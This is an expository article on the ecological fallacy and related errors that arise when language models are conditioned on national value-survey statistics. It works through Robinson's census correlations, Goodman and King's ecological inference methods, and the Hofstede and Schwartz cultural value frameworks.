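# The ecological fallacy in conditioning a language model on a population's value statistics

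## What does it mean to condition a model on a nation's values?

Developers and social scientists often want a language model to answer questions about religion, work or politics the way people in a particular country would. They condition the model by naming the country or describing its survey results in the prompt, or by training the model on material from that country. The statistics they use describe a nation, but the model's answers often read like those of one person. Moving from one to the other can introduce several errors, including the ecological fallacy, which is the inference that because two values go together across nations, they also go together among the people inside a nation. Social scientists have warned against this fallacy since the 1950s.

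True statistics about a nation can mislead about its citizens. In an imaginary country with three blocs of equal size, each bloc accepts a different two of three statements about the budget. Two thirds of the population therefore accepts each statement, although no citizen accepts all three.

| | Spend more on services | Cut taxes | Stop borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | accepts | accepts | rejects |
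| Bloc B | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Bloc C | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| National support | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Suppose a model is told about these three majorities and asked to speak as a citizen of the country. If it takes the majority side each time, it describes someone who wants more spending, lower taxes and no borrowing, a combination of views that nobody in the country holds.

The percentages leave out the correlation between the answers, a number from −1 to +1 that measures how far two things rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no such tendency. In this country, a third of the citizens want both more spending and lower taxes. If the two opinions were unrelated, the share would be two thirds of two thirds, or four ninths. The lower actual share gives a correlation of −0.5. Half of those who want more spending also want lower taxes, compared with everyone who opposes more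 spending.

In a second country, two thirds of the citizens accept all three statements and the remaining third reject all three. Support for each statement is again 67%, but the correlation between any two statements is +1, and the typical citizen accepts all three. A model given only the three percentages cannot distinguish the two countries.

A real model has more information than three percentages. Its training text includes many arguments about taxes and spending, and it may well have learned from them that people who want one often oppose the other. The example shows only that the missing information must come from outside the national figures.

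Those figures are marginal distributions. Each one gives the shares of a group that chose each answer to one question, without regard to their answers to other questions. An aggregate profile is a collection of these distributions, or of the group's average answers.

### What value surveys publish

Most of the numbers used for conditioning come from a few large surveys. The World Values Survey gives the same questionnaire to samples of the public around the world. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, a catalogue page from the German social science archive GESIS. The European Social Survey sends interviewers to randomly selected residents every two years, and 31 countries took part in the latest complete round, according to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data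 Now Available* (2025). The General Social Survey covers only the United States. NORC, the research organisation that runs it, publishes a cumulative file going back to 1972, with 75,699 rows according to *gss_all*, a documentation page for users of the statistics language R.

All three surveys release individual records, with one row per respondent and one column per question, so anyone can calculate how two answers correlate among people in one country. Everything else the surveys publish is a summary of these rows, and each summary loses some information.

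*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 15% of respondents in Andorra were very interested in politics, 29% somewhat interested, 28% not very interested and 28% not at all interested. This marginal distribution preserves the disagreement among Andorrans but drops every link to their other answers, so it cannot show whether, say, the very interested 15% are also more religious. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the national average is about 2.7. The average drops the disagreement as well, because a country where everyone was either somewhat or not very interested could have the same average.

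Another summary of a country's values is its position on the cultural map devised by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel of the World Values Survey. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and concerns how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and concerns how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

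Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, describe how a country is placed on the map. Respondents answer questions on ten indicators, including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. A statistical procedure condenses each respondent's ten answers into two scores, and the country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores. When Greco and colleagues rebuilt the map, the two scores captured 39% of the variation in the individual answers, so most of the differences between respondents were lost before the averaging.

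The announcement of the 2023 map nevertheless describes "human belief systems" as boiling down to these two dimensions. The map plots societies, and whether individual people's beliefs line up along the same two axes is a separate, contested question.

### From surveys to simulated respondents

Giving such surveys to language models became an established method between 2022 and 2023. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned the backgrounds of thousands of American survey participants into short first-person stories and had GPT-3 answer in each person's place, a method they named silicon sampling. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 American demographic groups, question by question. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to whole countries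 in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, and acknowledged in a footnote that averaging a country's answers hides how much its people disagree.

A persona is the description of a person or group that a model receives before it answers. A simulated respondent is a model prompted to answer a survey as one person. For example, *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) builds each persona from 20 facts in a real European Social Survey record and turns each coded fact into a sentence such as "I am female".

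Personas need not come from real people, though. Greco and colleagues combined every level of ten value variables and made each of the 93,312 resulting combinations a persona. Each combination therefore appears once, whether millions of people hold those values or nobody does.

Argyle and colleagues required that the relationships between ideas, backgrounds and behaviour among simulated respondents match those among real ones, and they called this "pattern correspondence". They did not take their method to imply that a model can simulate a specific individual. Matching percentages is a much weaker requirement than pattern correspondence, as the two invented countries show.

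### Four ways of conditioning

The simplest way to condition a model on a nation's values is to name the country in the prompt. Durmus and colleagues added the question "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" to each survey item. Researchers still use this method. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests country prompts on four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Because the prompt gives only the country's name, all other information about the country has to come from what the model learned in training.

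Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the task. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) includes two similar prompt templates. In one, the model must answer from the perspective of values "widely shared" in a culture. In the other, it must "simulate one respondent" from that culture, using a supplied demographic profile. An aggregate profile may be a good basis for answering as the culture, but it is a much weaker basis for answering as the respondent.

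A second way is to put the nation's average scores into the prompt. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, do this with the World Values Survey. For each variable, they compute the country's mean, find the answer option closest to it, and copy its wording. They join these phrases into a profile and give the person it describes a name common in that country.

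For Andorra, the rule would produce a citizen who is "not very interested" in politics, because the average answer of 2.7 rounds to 3. Only 28% of Andorrans gave that answer, and another answer was more common. Repeating the procedure over many questions combines averages in the same way that the three-bloc example combines majorities, and Dang and colleagues describe no check that any respondent gave the whole set of answers. However, their aim is to move a model towards a country's position on the cultural map, which is itself an average.

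National scores can also condition a model indirectly, through its training data. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) instruct two models to role-play a conversation, giving them cultural context from the Inglehart-Welzel map and from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. They then train smaller models on the conversations.

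The third way is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on national response distributions and so adjusts its internal weights. Cao and colleagues give a model a survey question, its answer options and the name of a country, and train it to assign each option a probability close to the share of that country's respondents who chose it. The Andorran entry shows the format of their data. For the question about politics, the target is 15, 29, 28 and 28%. Their training objective scores each question separately and has no term for which answers to different questions go together.

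A model could thus score perfectly and still be wrong about which combinations of answers people give. Suppose a model of the three-bloc country matched all three percentages but drew each answer independently of the others. About 30% of its simulated citizens (8 in 27) would then accept all three statements, though none of the country's actual citizens do.

The fourth way uses no survey statistics and instead trains the model on text written by members of the group. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) study one such model, OpinionGPT, which has a separate set of add-on weights for each of eleven groups. Its German version was trained on text from the Reddit forum r/AskAGerman. Unlike a table of percentages, such text can carry some information about which views go together, because a single post can contain two of its author's opinions. However, people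 who answer questions on Reddit are not a random sample of Germans.

### Two different mistakes

When a simulated citizen turns out badly, two errors of reasoning are easy to confuse, partly because writers often use "ecological fallacy" for both.

The fallacy of division is assuming that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. Here it means treating every member of a nation as the average member. Doing this separately for each question can produce a citizen who wants more spending, lower taxes and no borrowing. It can also produce a panel of a thousand simulated Andorrans who are all "not very interested" in politics.

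In the strict sense, the ecological fallacy is treating a between-group correlation as evidence about individual people. A between-group correlation compares group averages, with one data point per nation, so the fallacy requires more than one nation. A within-group correlation compares the members of one group, with one data point per person.

Suppose that across thirty countries support for public spending and support for tax cuts rise together, perhaps because people in poorer countries want more of everything. A model that had learned this pattern might simulate citizens who support spending as also supporting tax cuts, wherever they live. That would reverse the relationship in the three-bloc country, where the correlation is −0.5. The model might still reproduce all three figures of 67%, even though it had in effect simulated a different country.

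The two mistakes can therefore occur separately. Division produces simulated citizens who are too much alike, and if they all give identical answers, there is no correlation among them to get wrong. The ecological fallacy can produce citizens who differ from one another as much as real people do, but whose opinions are correlated in the wrong way. Evidence that simulated Germans or Indians are stereotyped, or that a model predicts individuals poorly, therefore does not by itself show that the model has substituted a correlation between nations for one within them. The question is whether conditioning a language model on a nation's value statistics produces simulated citizens whose values are correlated as they are among the people of that nation, or as they are across nations.

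## How can two values correlate one way across nations and the other way among people?

The standard example is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 American census to correlate race with illiteracy, once across regions and once across individuals.

He used the Census Bureau's nine divisions of the country as his regions. For each division, he calculated what percentage of residents aged ten and over were Black and what percentage were illiterate. The correlation between the two percentages across the nine divisions was 0.946. He then repeated the calculation for the 97 million individual residents, each recorded as Black or white and as literate or illiterate, and got 0.203.

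Both numbers are correct, but treating 0.946 as a correlation among individuals is the ecological fallacy. Robinson thought social scientists committed it constantly. He listed studies of crime, voting and birth rates that were meant to be about individuals but had figures only for areas, and that drew conclusions about individuals from those figures without saying so.

Race and illiteracy correlate in the same direction among individuals and across states, but foreign birth and illiteracy correlate in opposite directions. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, compared with 3% of native-born residents, so the correlation among individuals was weakly positive. Across states, it was clearly negative. Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than native-born residents.

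| Correlation of illiteracy with | Among individuals | Across 48 states | Across nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| foreign birth | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

Robinson did not explain the reversal. The usual explanation is that illiteracy was high in the South and most immigrants had settled elsewhere, in states where schools were better and nearly all the native-born could read. States with many immigrants therefore had few illiterates, although an immigrant was about three times as likely to be illiterate as a native-born person.

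Robinson also printed the counts for four of the nine divisions. In the Middle Atlantic states, 3.7% of Black residents and 3.5% of white residents were illiterate, so the correlation within that division is practically zero. In the other three (New England, the East North Central states and the Pacific coast), it is between 0.01 and 0.04. Subtracting all four from the national totals shows that in the remaining five divisions, three of them southern, 19% of Black residents were illiterate, compared with 3% of white residents.

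So even the individual correlation of 0.203 describes most places poorly. *Response*, a later reanalysis of Robinson's data, found that the Jim Crow education laws of the segregated states strongly affected illiteracy, most of all among Black people. It warns against both the ecological fallacy and an "individualistic fallacy," in which a researcher studies individuals and ignores the places they live in. Similarly, a correlation between two values computed over all the respondents in a world survey may be as misleading about Germans as 0.203 was about New Yorkers.

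### Splitting a correlation into two parts

An exact equation relates the correlation between groups, the correlation within them and the pooled correlation. Robinson left out its derivation to save space, but it is short enough to give here.

Take one person's score on a value X and subtract the average of everyone in the survey. The difference has two parts: how far the person is from the average of their own nation, and how far that nation is from the overall average. The same holds for a second value, Y. The covariance of X and Y is the average product of the two differences, so it breaks into four products. Two of these multiply a personal difference by a national one, and they cancel, because the personal differences within any nation add up to zero. That leaves

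cov(X, Y) = cov(between nations) + cov(within nations)

The variance of X splits in the same way. If ηx² is the share of it that lies between nations, the national averages have a standard deviation of ηx times the overall one, and the personal differences have a standard deviation of √(1 − ηx²) times the overall one. A covariance is just a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Substituting these and dividing both sides by the overall standard deviations of X and Y gives

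r(pooled) = ηx · ηy · r(between) + √(1 − ηx²) · √(1 − ηy²) · r(within)

This equation weights each nation by its number of respondents, so a survey with similar sample sizes in every country gives Andorra about as much weight as India. Weighting by population instead would change all three correlations. Since r(within) is a single figure for all nations together, it can hide differences between nations like those between the Middle Atlantic and the South.

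Suppose a survey measures two values, respect for tradition and generosity to strangers. Differences between nations account for 20% of the variation in the first and 10% in the second. Across nations the two values correlate at −0.9, so more traditional nations strongly tend to be less generous. Within nations they correlate at +0.3, so people who are more traditional than their compatriots tend to be somewhat more generous.

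Between nations: √0.20 × √0.10 × (−0.9) = −0.127

Within nations: √0.80 × √0.90 × 0.3 = +0.255

Pooled: −0.127 + 0.255 = +0.128, or about +0.13

The correlation of −0.9 across nations contributes only half as much to the pooled figure as the correlation of +0.3 within them, because most of the variation lies among people of the same nation. A scatter plot of the national averages would show a tight downward line. A sociologist or language model that applied this pattern to individuals would expect more traditional citizens to be less generous, and would typically be wrong about the direction.

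The pooled correlation can also mislead, because its sign depends on how much of the variation lies between nations. In the next table, the two correlations stay at −0.9 and +0.3, and only the share of variation between nations changes. That share is the same for both values.

| Share of variation between nations | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| 5% | +0.24 |
| 10% | +0.18 |
| 25% | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.30 |
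| 90% | −0.78 |

At 50%, a researcher who pooled every individual record across nations would find that traditional people are less generous, even though within nations they are more generous. The next section covers how large these shares are for real values.

The equation also helps explain why Robinson's correlations grew from 0.773 to 0.946 when he moved from states to divisions. Merging small areas into large ones averages away local differences, so less of the variation lies between areas. A given amount of covariance is then divided by less variation, and the correlation rises. Robinson expected this to outweigh a smaller effect that lowers the correlation. Correlations between values will likewise usually be stronger across continents or cultural zones than across countries, even with the same respondents, so part of their strength comes from where the borders are drawn.

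Robinson then asked when an ecological correlation would equal the individual one. By his equation, this requires the correlation within areas to be at least as strong as the pooled correlation. He believed this almost never happens, because people in one area are relatively alike, so their traits correlate less strongly. He concluded that ecological correlations cannot replace individual ones.

Later work showed that this was too sweeping, but for nations with the shares of variance in the invented survey, his condition would require the within-nation correlation to be about 1% larger than the between-nation one. Two values would have to correlate among compatriots almost exactly as they do across nations, and a researcher with only national averages cannot tell whether they do.

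### What the percentages leave open

National percentages limit the remaining unknown, r(within), but do not determine it, as the three-bloc country showed. Suppose 60% of a nation holds view A and 60% holds view B. At most 60% can hold both, if the same people hold each view. At least 20% must hold both, because the two groups add up to 120% and the 20 points above 100 must be people counted twice. Any overlap from 20% to 60% fits the figures.

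If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. For yes-or-no views with these percentages, the correlation is the actual overlap minus 0.36, divided by 0.24 (0.6 × 0.4). It can therefore range from (0.20 − 0.36) / 0.24 = −0.67 to (0.60 − 0.36) / 0.24 = +1. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, attribute limits of this kind to a 1953 paper by Duncan and Davis.

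The Duncan–Davis bounds need no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful. King's *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997) gives an example from a court case about voting districts in Ohio. One district had 55,054 Black and 25,706 white residents of voting age, and the Democratic candidate received 19,896 votes. Anywhere from none to all of those votes could have come from Black residents.

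Near-unanimity narrows the bounds on how many people hold both views. If 95% of a nation holds view A and 90% holds view B, then between 85% and 90% hold both, so the typical citizen does too. But the correlation between the views can still be anything from −0.08 to +0.69, because it depends on how much the small minorities who reject each view overlap.

Adding more groups does not solve the problem either. King illustrates this with a case based on a 1919 study of how women had voted in Portland, Oregon. In his example, there are two precincts of 100 voters each. In one, 40% of voters are women and 40% of voters oppose a proposal. In the other, both figures are 60%. Opposition is higher where there are more women, and every woman and no man might have voted against the proposal. But the totals would be the same if 80% of the men and only 20% of the women had opposed it, with 40 men voting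 against it in the first precinct, and all 40 men and 20 of the women in the second.

Researchers can tighten the bounds by accepting some assumptions. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, assumed that people's behaviour varies linearly with the make-up of their area, and tested the method on 459 datasets with known answers. In the datasets that met their rules for using it, the method narrowed the bounds by about 45% on average, and the bounds still contained the true answer more than 97% of the time. However, the 459 datasets had an average of 5,165 areas each, compared with the 66 countries and territories in the latest World Values Survey.

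### What Goodman's regression assumes

To get a single estimate in place of a range, a researcher has to assume more. The starting point is an identity that holds in every nation:

share holding B = (share holding A) × (rate of B among people who hold A) + (share not holding A) × (rate of B among the rest)

Surveys give the shares of people in each nation who hold A and who hold B, but not the rate of B among people who hold A or the rate among the rest. Each nation therefore adds one equation and two unknowns. In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described a solution that treats the two rates as the same in every nation. The nations should then fall along a straight line, with some noise, and ordinary regression can estimate that line. Extending it to the point where everyone holds A gives the rate of B among people who hold A, and extending it to the point where nobody does gives the rate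 among the rest.

Suppose that in one nation 20% of people are religious and 50% want higher pensions, and in another 80% are religious and 35% want higher pensions. Goodman's line through these points implies that 30% of religious people want higher pensions, compared with 55% of everyone else. But the truth could be this:

| | Religious share | Support among the religious | Support among the rest | National support |
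|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation 1 | 20% | 66% | 46% | 50% |
| Nation 2 | 80% | 39% | 19% | 35% |

In both nations, support is 20 points higher among religious people than among non-religious people. The regression estimates that it is 25 points lower, because something else about the second nation lowers support among everyone there.

Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015), in *Ecological fallacy and covariates*, show that Goodman's regression can still work when the rates vary from place to place, as long as the variation is uncorrelated with the make-up of the places. Kuriwaki and McCartan add that the rates must not depend on population size either, and they note that Goodman himself warned against relying on such constancy.

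This condition is hard to meet for values across nations. Religious people in very religious countries would have to want higher pensions about as often as religious people in secular countries do, and the same would have to hold for non-religious people. But very religious and very secular countries also differ in wealth, schooling and the pensions they already pay, and at least some of these differences probably affect what people want.

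The regression's errors are easy to notice when it gives an impossible percentage, but not when it gives a plausible one, such as 70%. In the Ohio case, an expert witness used a version of the regression and reported that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had chosen the Democrat. King reprints all 23 of the witness's estimates, and 13 are above 100%.

The assumption is difficult to check with the same aggregate data. Gnaldi and colleagues point out that the errors left over from a regression are always uncorrelated with the variables that went into it, whether or not the assumption is true. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018), however, argues that regression can test for the bias if the rates vary randomly from group to group.

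Aggregate data can show some violations. If one group's rate drifts faster than the other's as the make-up of nations changes, the points form a curve. In the example above, however, both rates fall by 27 points. If they fell steadily between the two nations, every nation in between would lie exactly on the straight line, and the data would not show the violation.

### Firebaugh's rule

In 1978 the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh stated the condition in a way that applies to scores as well as to yes-or-no views. Suppose a person's score on Y depends on their own score on X and also on the average X of their nation:

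Y = a + b · (own X) + c · (national average of X) + error

Averaging this over everyone in a nation gives

average Y = a + (b + c) · (average X) + average error

The line for people in the same country thus has a slope of b, and the line through the national averages has a slope of b + c. By Firebaugh's rule, the two slopes are equal only if c is zero, meaning that the national average makes no difference once the individual's own score is known. In the invented survey of tradition and generosity, measured in overall standard deviations, b is about +0.32 and b + c is about −0.64. The effect of the national average, c, is about −0.95, three times as large as the effect of a person's own score.

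The rule is plausible for some subjects. *Within- and between-group regression for improving the robustness of causal claims* discusses people who drank water contaminated with the industrial chemical PFOA. Given the amount of PFOA in a person's own blood, the district average should have no further effect on that person's health. The same article notes, however, that real effects of surroundings are very common in research on social causes of illness, and that sociologists have known about them since Émile Durkheim's nineteenth-century work on regional suicide rates.

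Values seem closer to Durkheim's case than to the chemical. Whether a mildly religious person accepts divorce probably depends in part on how devout the neighbours are. But c can also reflect other differences between nations. Firebaugh's *Assessing Group Effects* treats the effect of a group's average as a special case of a broader group effect, which also covers every other way groups differ. If religious nations are poorer and poverty changes attitudes, a regression that leaves out wealth will find a nonzero c even if neighbours have no influence.

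When the rule does hold, it guarantees only the slope. Suppose a person's own religiosity has the same modest effect on some attitude everywhere, c is zero, and everything else that shapes the attitude varies randomly from person to person. These random differences mostly cancel out in national averages, so the correlation across nations could be near +1, while the correlation among individuals might be only +0.3. Someone who used the national correlation to judge how closely religiosity and the attitude are related among individuals would greatly overestimate it, despite having the right sign and slope.

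Researchers can estimate c if they have individual records. Burstein (1978), in *Assessing Differences Between Grouped and Individual-Level Regression Coefficients*, compared Firebaugh's approach to forecasting the bias from grouping with an older one, and found Firebaugh's slightly more accurate. Both methods need individual data, and a researcher who has those data can compute the relationship among individuals directly and has little reason to infer it from averages.

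### King's method and the argument over it

King tried to improve on Goodman by combining regression with the bounds. In any one precinct, the two rates are unknown, but the identity implies that the higher the rate is among Black voters, the lower it must be among everyone else. On a graph with one rate on each axis, the possible pairs form a line. King assumed that the true pairs from all precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%. He estimated that distribution from all the lines together, and then estimated each precinct's rates from the part of its line where the distribution is densest. This gives every precinct its own estimates, which always fall within the bounds.

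He described this as a solution that works in practice, though he also wrote that no method could be accurate in every instance. In *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem*, a review first published in 1998, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009) called the announcement premature. They ran the method on data where they knew the true values and found its estimates far from those values but close to the estimates from ordinary ecological regression. The diagnostics meant to warn of failure were unreliable.

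In their tests, a much cruder method did better. The "neighborhood model" assumes that everyone in a precinct is equally likely to vote a certain way, whatever their ethnicity. If 100 of 500 registered voters are Hispanic and a candidate gets 90 votes, the model assigns a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters. Applied to nations, it would mean that people who hold view A are as likely as their compatriots to hold view B, so every within-nation correlation would be zero. The same is true of simulated respondents whose answers are drawn independently from national percentages, a problem that a later section examines.

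King (1999), in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research*, replied that the reviewers had misunderstood earlier research, his approach and their own results. He also complained that they had refused to share their data and software. His critics, Freedman, Klein and colleagues (2009), granted in *Rejoinder to King* that the method works on some datasets. They objected that it fails on others and that its diagnostics "do not discriminate between probable successes and probable failures".

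Other tests have had mixed results. Gnaldi and colleagues report that one researcher could not distinguish the estimates of King's basic method from those of ecological regression, and that another, who studied voter registration in New Orleans, found that King's extended version with extra variables performed best.

The critics appear to have been right on the main theoretical point. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that King's basic model, like Goodman's, assumes that the voting rates of a precinct's racial groups are unrelated to the precinct's racial make-up. King's added structure often makes the estimates more precise when this assumption holds, but it does not remove the bias when the assumption fails. King's book includes extensions for such cases, but they require further information or assumptions.

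Applied to values, King's basic model assumes that the rates at which religious and non-religious citizens hold any other view come from the same distribution in very religious and very secular nations. Each group's rates would then differ between these nations only by chance. This assumption is hardly more plausible than Goodman's.

### Tests against known answers

Kuriwaki and McCartan begin their reassessment with George Wallace, the segregationist who ran for president in 1968. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported voting for him. Counties with more Black residents gave him fewer votes in South Carolina but more in North Carolina. His support among white North Carolinians was highest in the places where more Black people lived. A naive regression on the North Carolina counties would wrongly suggest that Black residents preferred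 him.

As with other confounding, the remedy is to control for whatever makes the rates differ. Researchers then need only assume that, among areas alike in the controlled variables, such as income or region, the rates are unrelated to the make-up of the population. Aggregate data cannot prove this, but researchers can calculate how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn their result.

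Controls can make estimates less precise, though. In the Wallace case, the share of a county's population that was enslaved in 1860 would be a sensible control, since it probably influenced both the later racial make-up and white voters' attitudes. But it predicts the racial make-up so well that controlling for it would leave little variation from which to estimate the effect of racial make-up.

This trade-off is likely to be worse with nations. A fair comparison of religious and secular countries might control for wealth, schooling, political history and the dominant religion. These factors are related to one another and to how religious a country is, and there are few countries to compare. After these adjustments, the estimate could depend on a handful of unusual countries.

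Kuriwaki and McCartan then tested several methods on data with known answers. North Carolina's public voter file records the race and party of each registered voter, about 5.1 million people in 2,465 precincts. Among Black voters, 73.8% were registered Democrats, compared with 19.5% of white voters, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points. A newer method that controlled for education, income, age, population density and distance from a city removed about six points of the error. All the methods overestimated the gap, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the regression.

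The second test used anonymous ballots from 2020, covering 63 congressional districts. These show how often people who voted for one party's presidential candidate chose the other party for the House of Representatives. About 5% did, and the methods generally underestimated this share. In the ballots from one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican incumbent for the House. A straight line fitted to the precinct results gave an estimate of 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had chosen the incumbent.

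The cause was similar to the one in North Carolina. Voters are least likely to split their vote in precincts where nearly everyone supports their party, and these precincts again have the most influence on the fitted line. Controls helped only a little because the problem came from the make-up of the precincts.

Vote splitting is a useful comparison for value surveys because a person who splits a vote combines preferences in a way that goes against the general pattern. In both tests, the methods made two characteristics look more closely linked than they were. If the same happened with nations, someone working from national averages would expect citizens to fit the pattern more closely than they do. This is only a guess, because voters in American precincts differ in many ways from respondents in a world survey.

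The third test involves a much weaker relationship. Gnaldi and colleagues studied a 2012 primary election in Palermo whose records showed the age and sex of 564,405 eligible voters and whether each had voted. The researchers totaled the figures for each of 593 polling stations and tried to recover turnout by age and sex from the totals. All three methods they used gave results substantially different from the individual records.

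The reason was that turnout within each age and sex group was strongly correlated with the size of that group at the polling station, which the assumption rules out. Gnaldi and colleagues had shown that the group sizes are the right variables to control for, but controlling for them did not remove the bias. Age and sex predicted turnout very poorly, and the team concluded that even a suitable model cannot give unbiased estimates when the link is so weak. Many pairs of survey answers may be just as weakly related within a nation, and a researcher comparing national averages would have about a ninth as many data points as there were polling stations in Palermo.

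## Are values organised the same way within nations as between them?

National averages alone cannot show whether two values that go together across nations also go together among people within a nation. Researchers can check this with individual records, and psychologists and political scientists have argued about the results for more than forty years. The argument grew out of the work of Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist whose 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* made the nation the usual unit for comparing cultures.

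### Hofstede's national dimensions

Hofstede had inherited employee surveys from IBM, his former employer, with more than 100,000 questionnaires about work values from 40 countries. In *The concept of culture*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he writes that he first tried to analyse the answers across individuals, as a psychologist would. After a long struggle, he found they made much more sense when he compared countries' average answers.

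These averages varied along four dimensions. Power distance is how much people accept that power is unequal, and uncertainty avoidance is how uneasy they feel about the unknown. Individualism concerns whether people look after themselves or depend on close-knit groups, and masculinity concerns how much a society values achievement and assertiveness. Hofstede later added long-term orientation and indulgence.

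The dimensions did not show up among individuals partly because nationality explained so little of what individuals answered. McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, cites Hofstede's own figure, which is that 4.2% of the total variation lay between countries. If two questions both have that share, the equation for splitting a pooled correlation becomes

r(pooled) = 0.042 · r(between) + 0.958 · r(within)

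Suppose the two questions correlate at 0.9 across countries and not at all among people in the same country. The correlation across all individuals would then be about 0.04, far too weak to suggest a dimension. Averaging the answers by country makes the pattern visible because, with some 2,500 questionnaires per country, personal differences mostly cancel out and the small national differences remain.

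Hofstede also makes the stronger claim that questions that correlate across nations usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even show the reverse relationship, because the individuals in a society "often supplement each other". For example, a country might have many employees who fear contradicting the boss and many who want a boss who gives orders. Within any one office, though, the most frightened employees might be the ones who most want the boss to consult them.

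He uses "ecological fallacy" to mean applying a national score to a person, such as assuming that a Japanese employee is a collectivist because Japan scores that way. Strictly, that is the fallacy of division. But his remark about the questions also rules out the ecological inference, since by his own account his dimensions do not show which views go together in one person.

The dimensions also depend on what researchers ask. Hofstede (2019) describes how the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, at his suggestion, reanalysed a survey of students in nine countries at the national level. Bond found four dimensions, each of which correlated significantly with one of Hofstede's. That is weak support, since there were sixteen possible pairings and only nine data points. Bond and some Chinese colleagues then designed a new questionnaire, which students in 23 countries completed. Three of its four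 dimensions matched Hofstede's. The fourth was new and became long-term orientation, while uncertainty avoidance was missing. Hofstede explained that each survey had missed a dimension because it lacked the relevant questions.

### The reliability of Hofstede's questionnaire

Hofstede turned his questions into a standard questionnaire, the Values Survey Module, and researchers can download the latest version free from his *VSM 2013* page. Each of its six scales has four questions. For the individualism scale, for example, respondents say how important it is for a job to leave time for personal life, to be secure, to be interesting and to win the respect of family and friends.

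If the four questions measure one national trait, countries that score high on one should score high on the others. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of questions and with their average correlation. For k questions with an average correlation of r,

alpha = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Researchers commonly want an alpha above 0.70, which for four questions means an average correlation between them of about 0.37. A negative alpha means the questions correlate negatively on average, so adding them up makes little sense.

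In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of the scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They computed alpha from country averages, the level Hofstede intended the scales for. The average correlations in the table are calculated from their alphas.

| Scale | Alpha in Hofstede's 1980 study | Alpha across 57 countries | Average correlation between questions | Correlation with published country scores |
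|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | 0.84 | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | – | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

An earlier team had found similarly poor and sometimes negative alphas for the 1994 version of the questionnaire in 23 countries. Hofstede replied that the scales had to be reliable because the questionnaire's country scores were well validated, and that poorly matched samples might explain the low alphas. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore repeated their analysis on a much more uniform group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. The alphas were still far too low, at 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37.

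This problem differs from the ecological fallacy, which is the mistake of applying a real pattern between nations to people. These three scales showed hardly any pattern between nations to begin with. The result does not discredit the older published scores in the same way. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a meta-analysis in which later studies matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly closely, though the match weakened over time. When developers describe a country to a model in Hofstede's terms, they usually have those published scores in mind rather than fresh answers to the 2013 questionnaire.

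### Schwartz's two sets of values

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started with the values of individuals. His survey asks people to rate 56 values, such as freedom or social order, as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped these into ten basic values and arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values serve compatible goals and opposite values conflict. Stimulation, the taste for novelty and excitement, lies roughly opposite conformity and security.

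He drew up a separate list for nations, with seven orientations that form three oppositions. Embeddedness in a group is opposed to intellectual and emotional autonomy, hierarchy to egalitarianism, and mastery of the world to harmony with it. Each opposition concerns a problem that every society has to solve, such as how to get people to act responsibly towards one another.

Schwartz (2011), in *Values*, writes that one theory would be enough for both individual values and cultural orientations if culture were "simply personality writ large". He rejects that assumption because basic values are part of an individual's personality, while cultural orientations underlie and justify a society's institutions. McSweeney takes an example from Schwartz's earlier work of a hung jury, which is indecisive as a group because its members are decisive and disagree.

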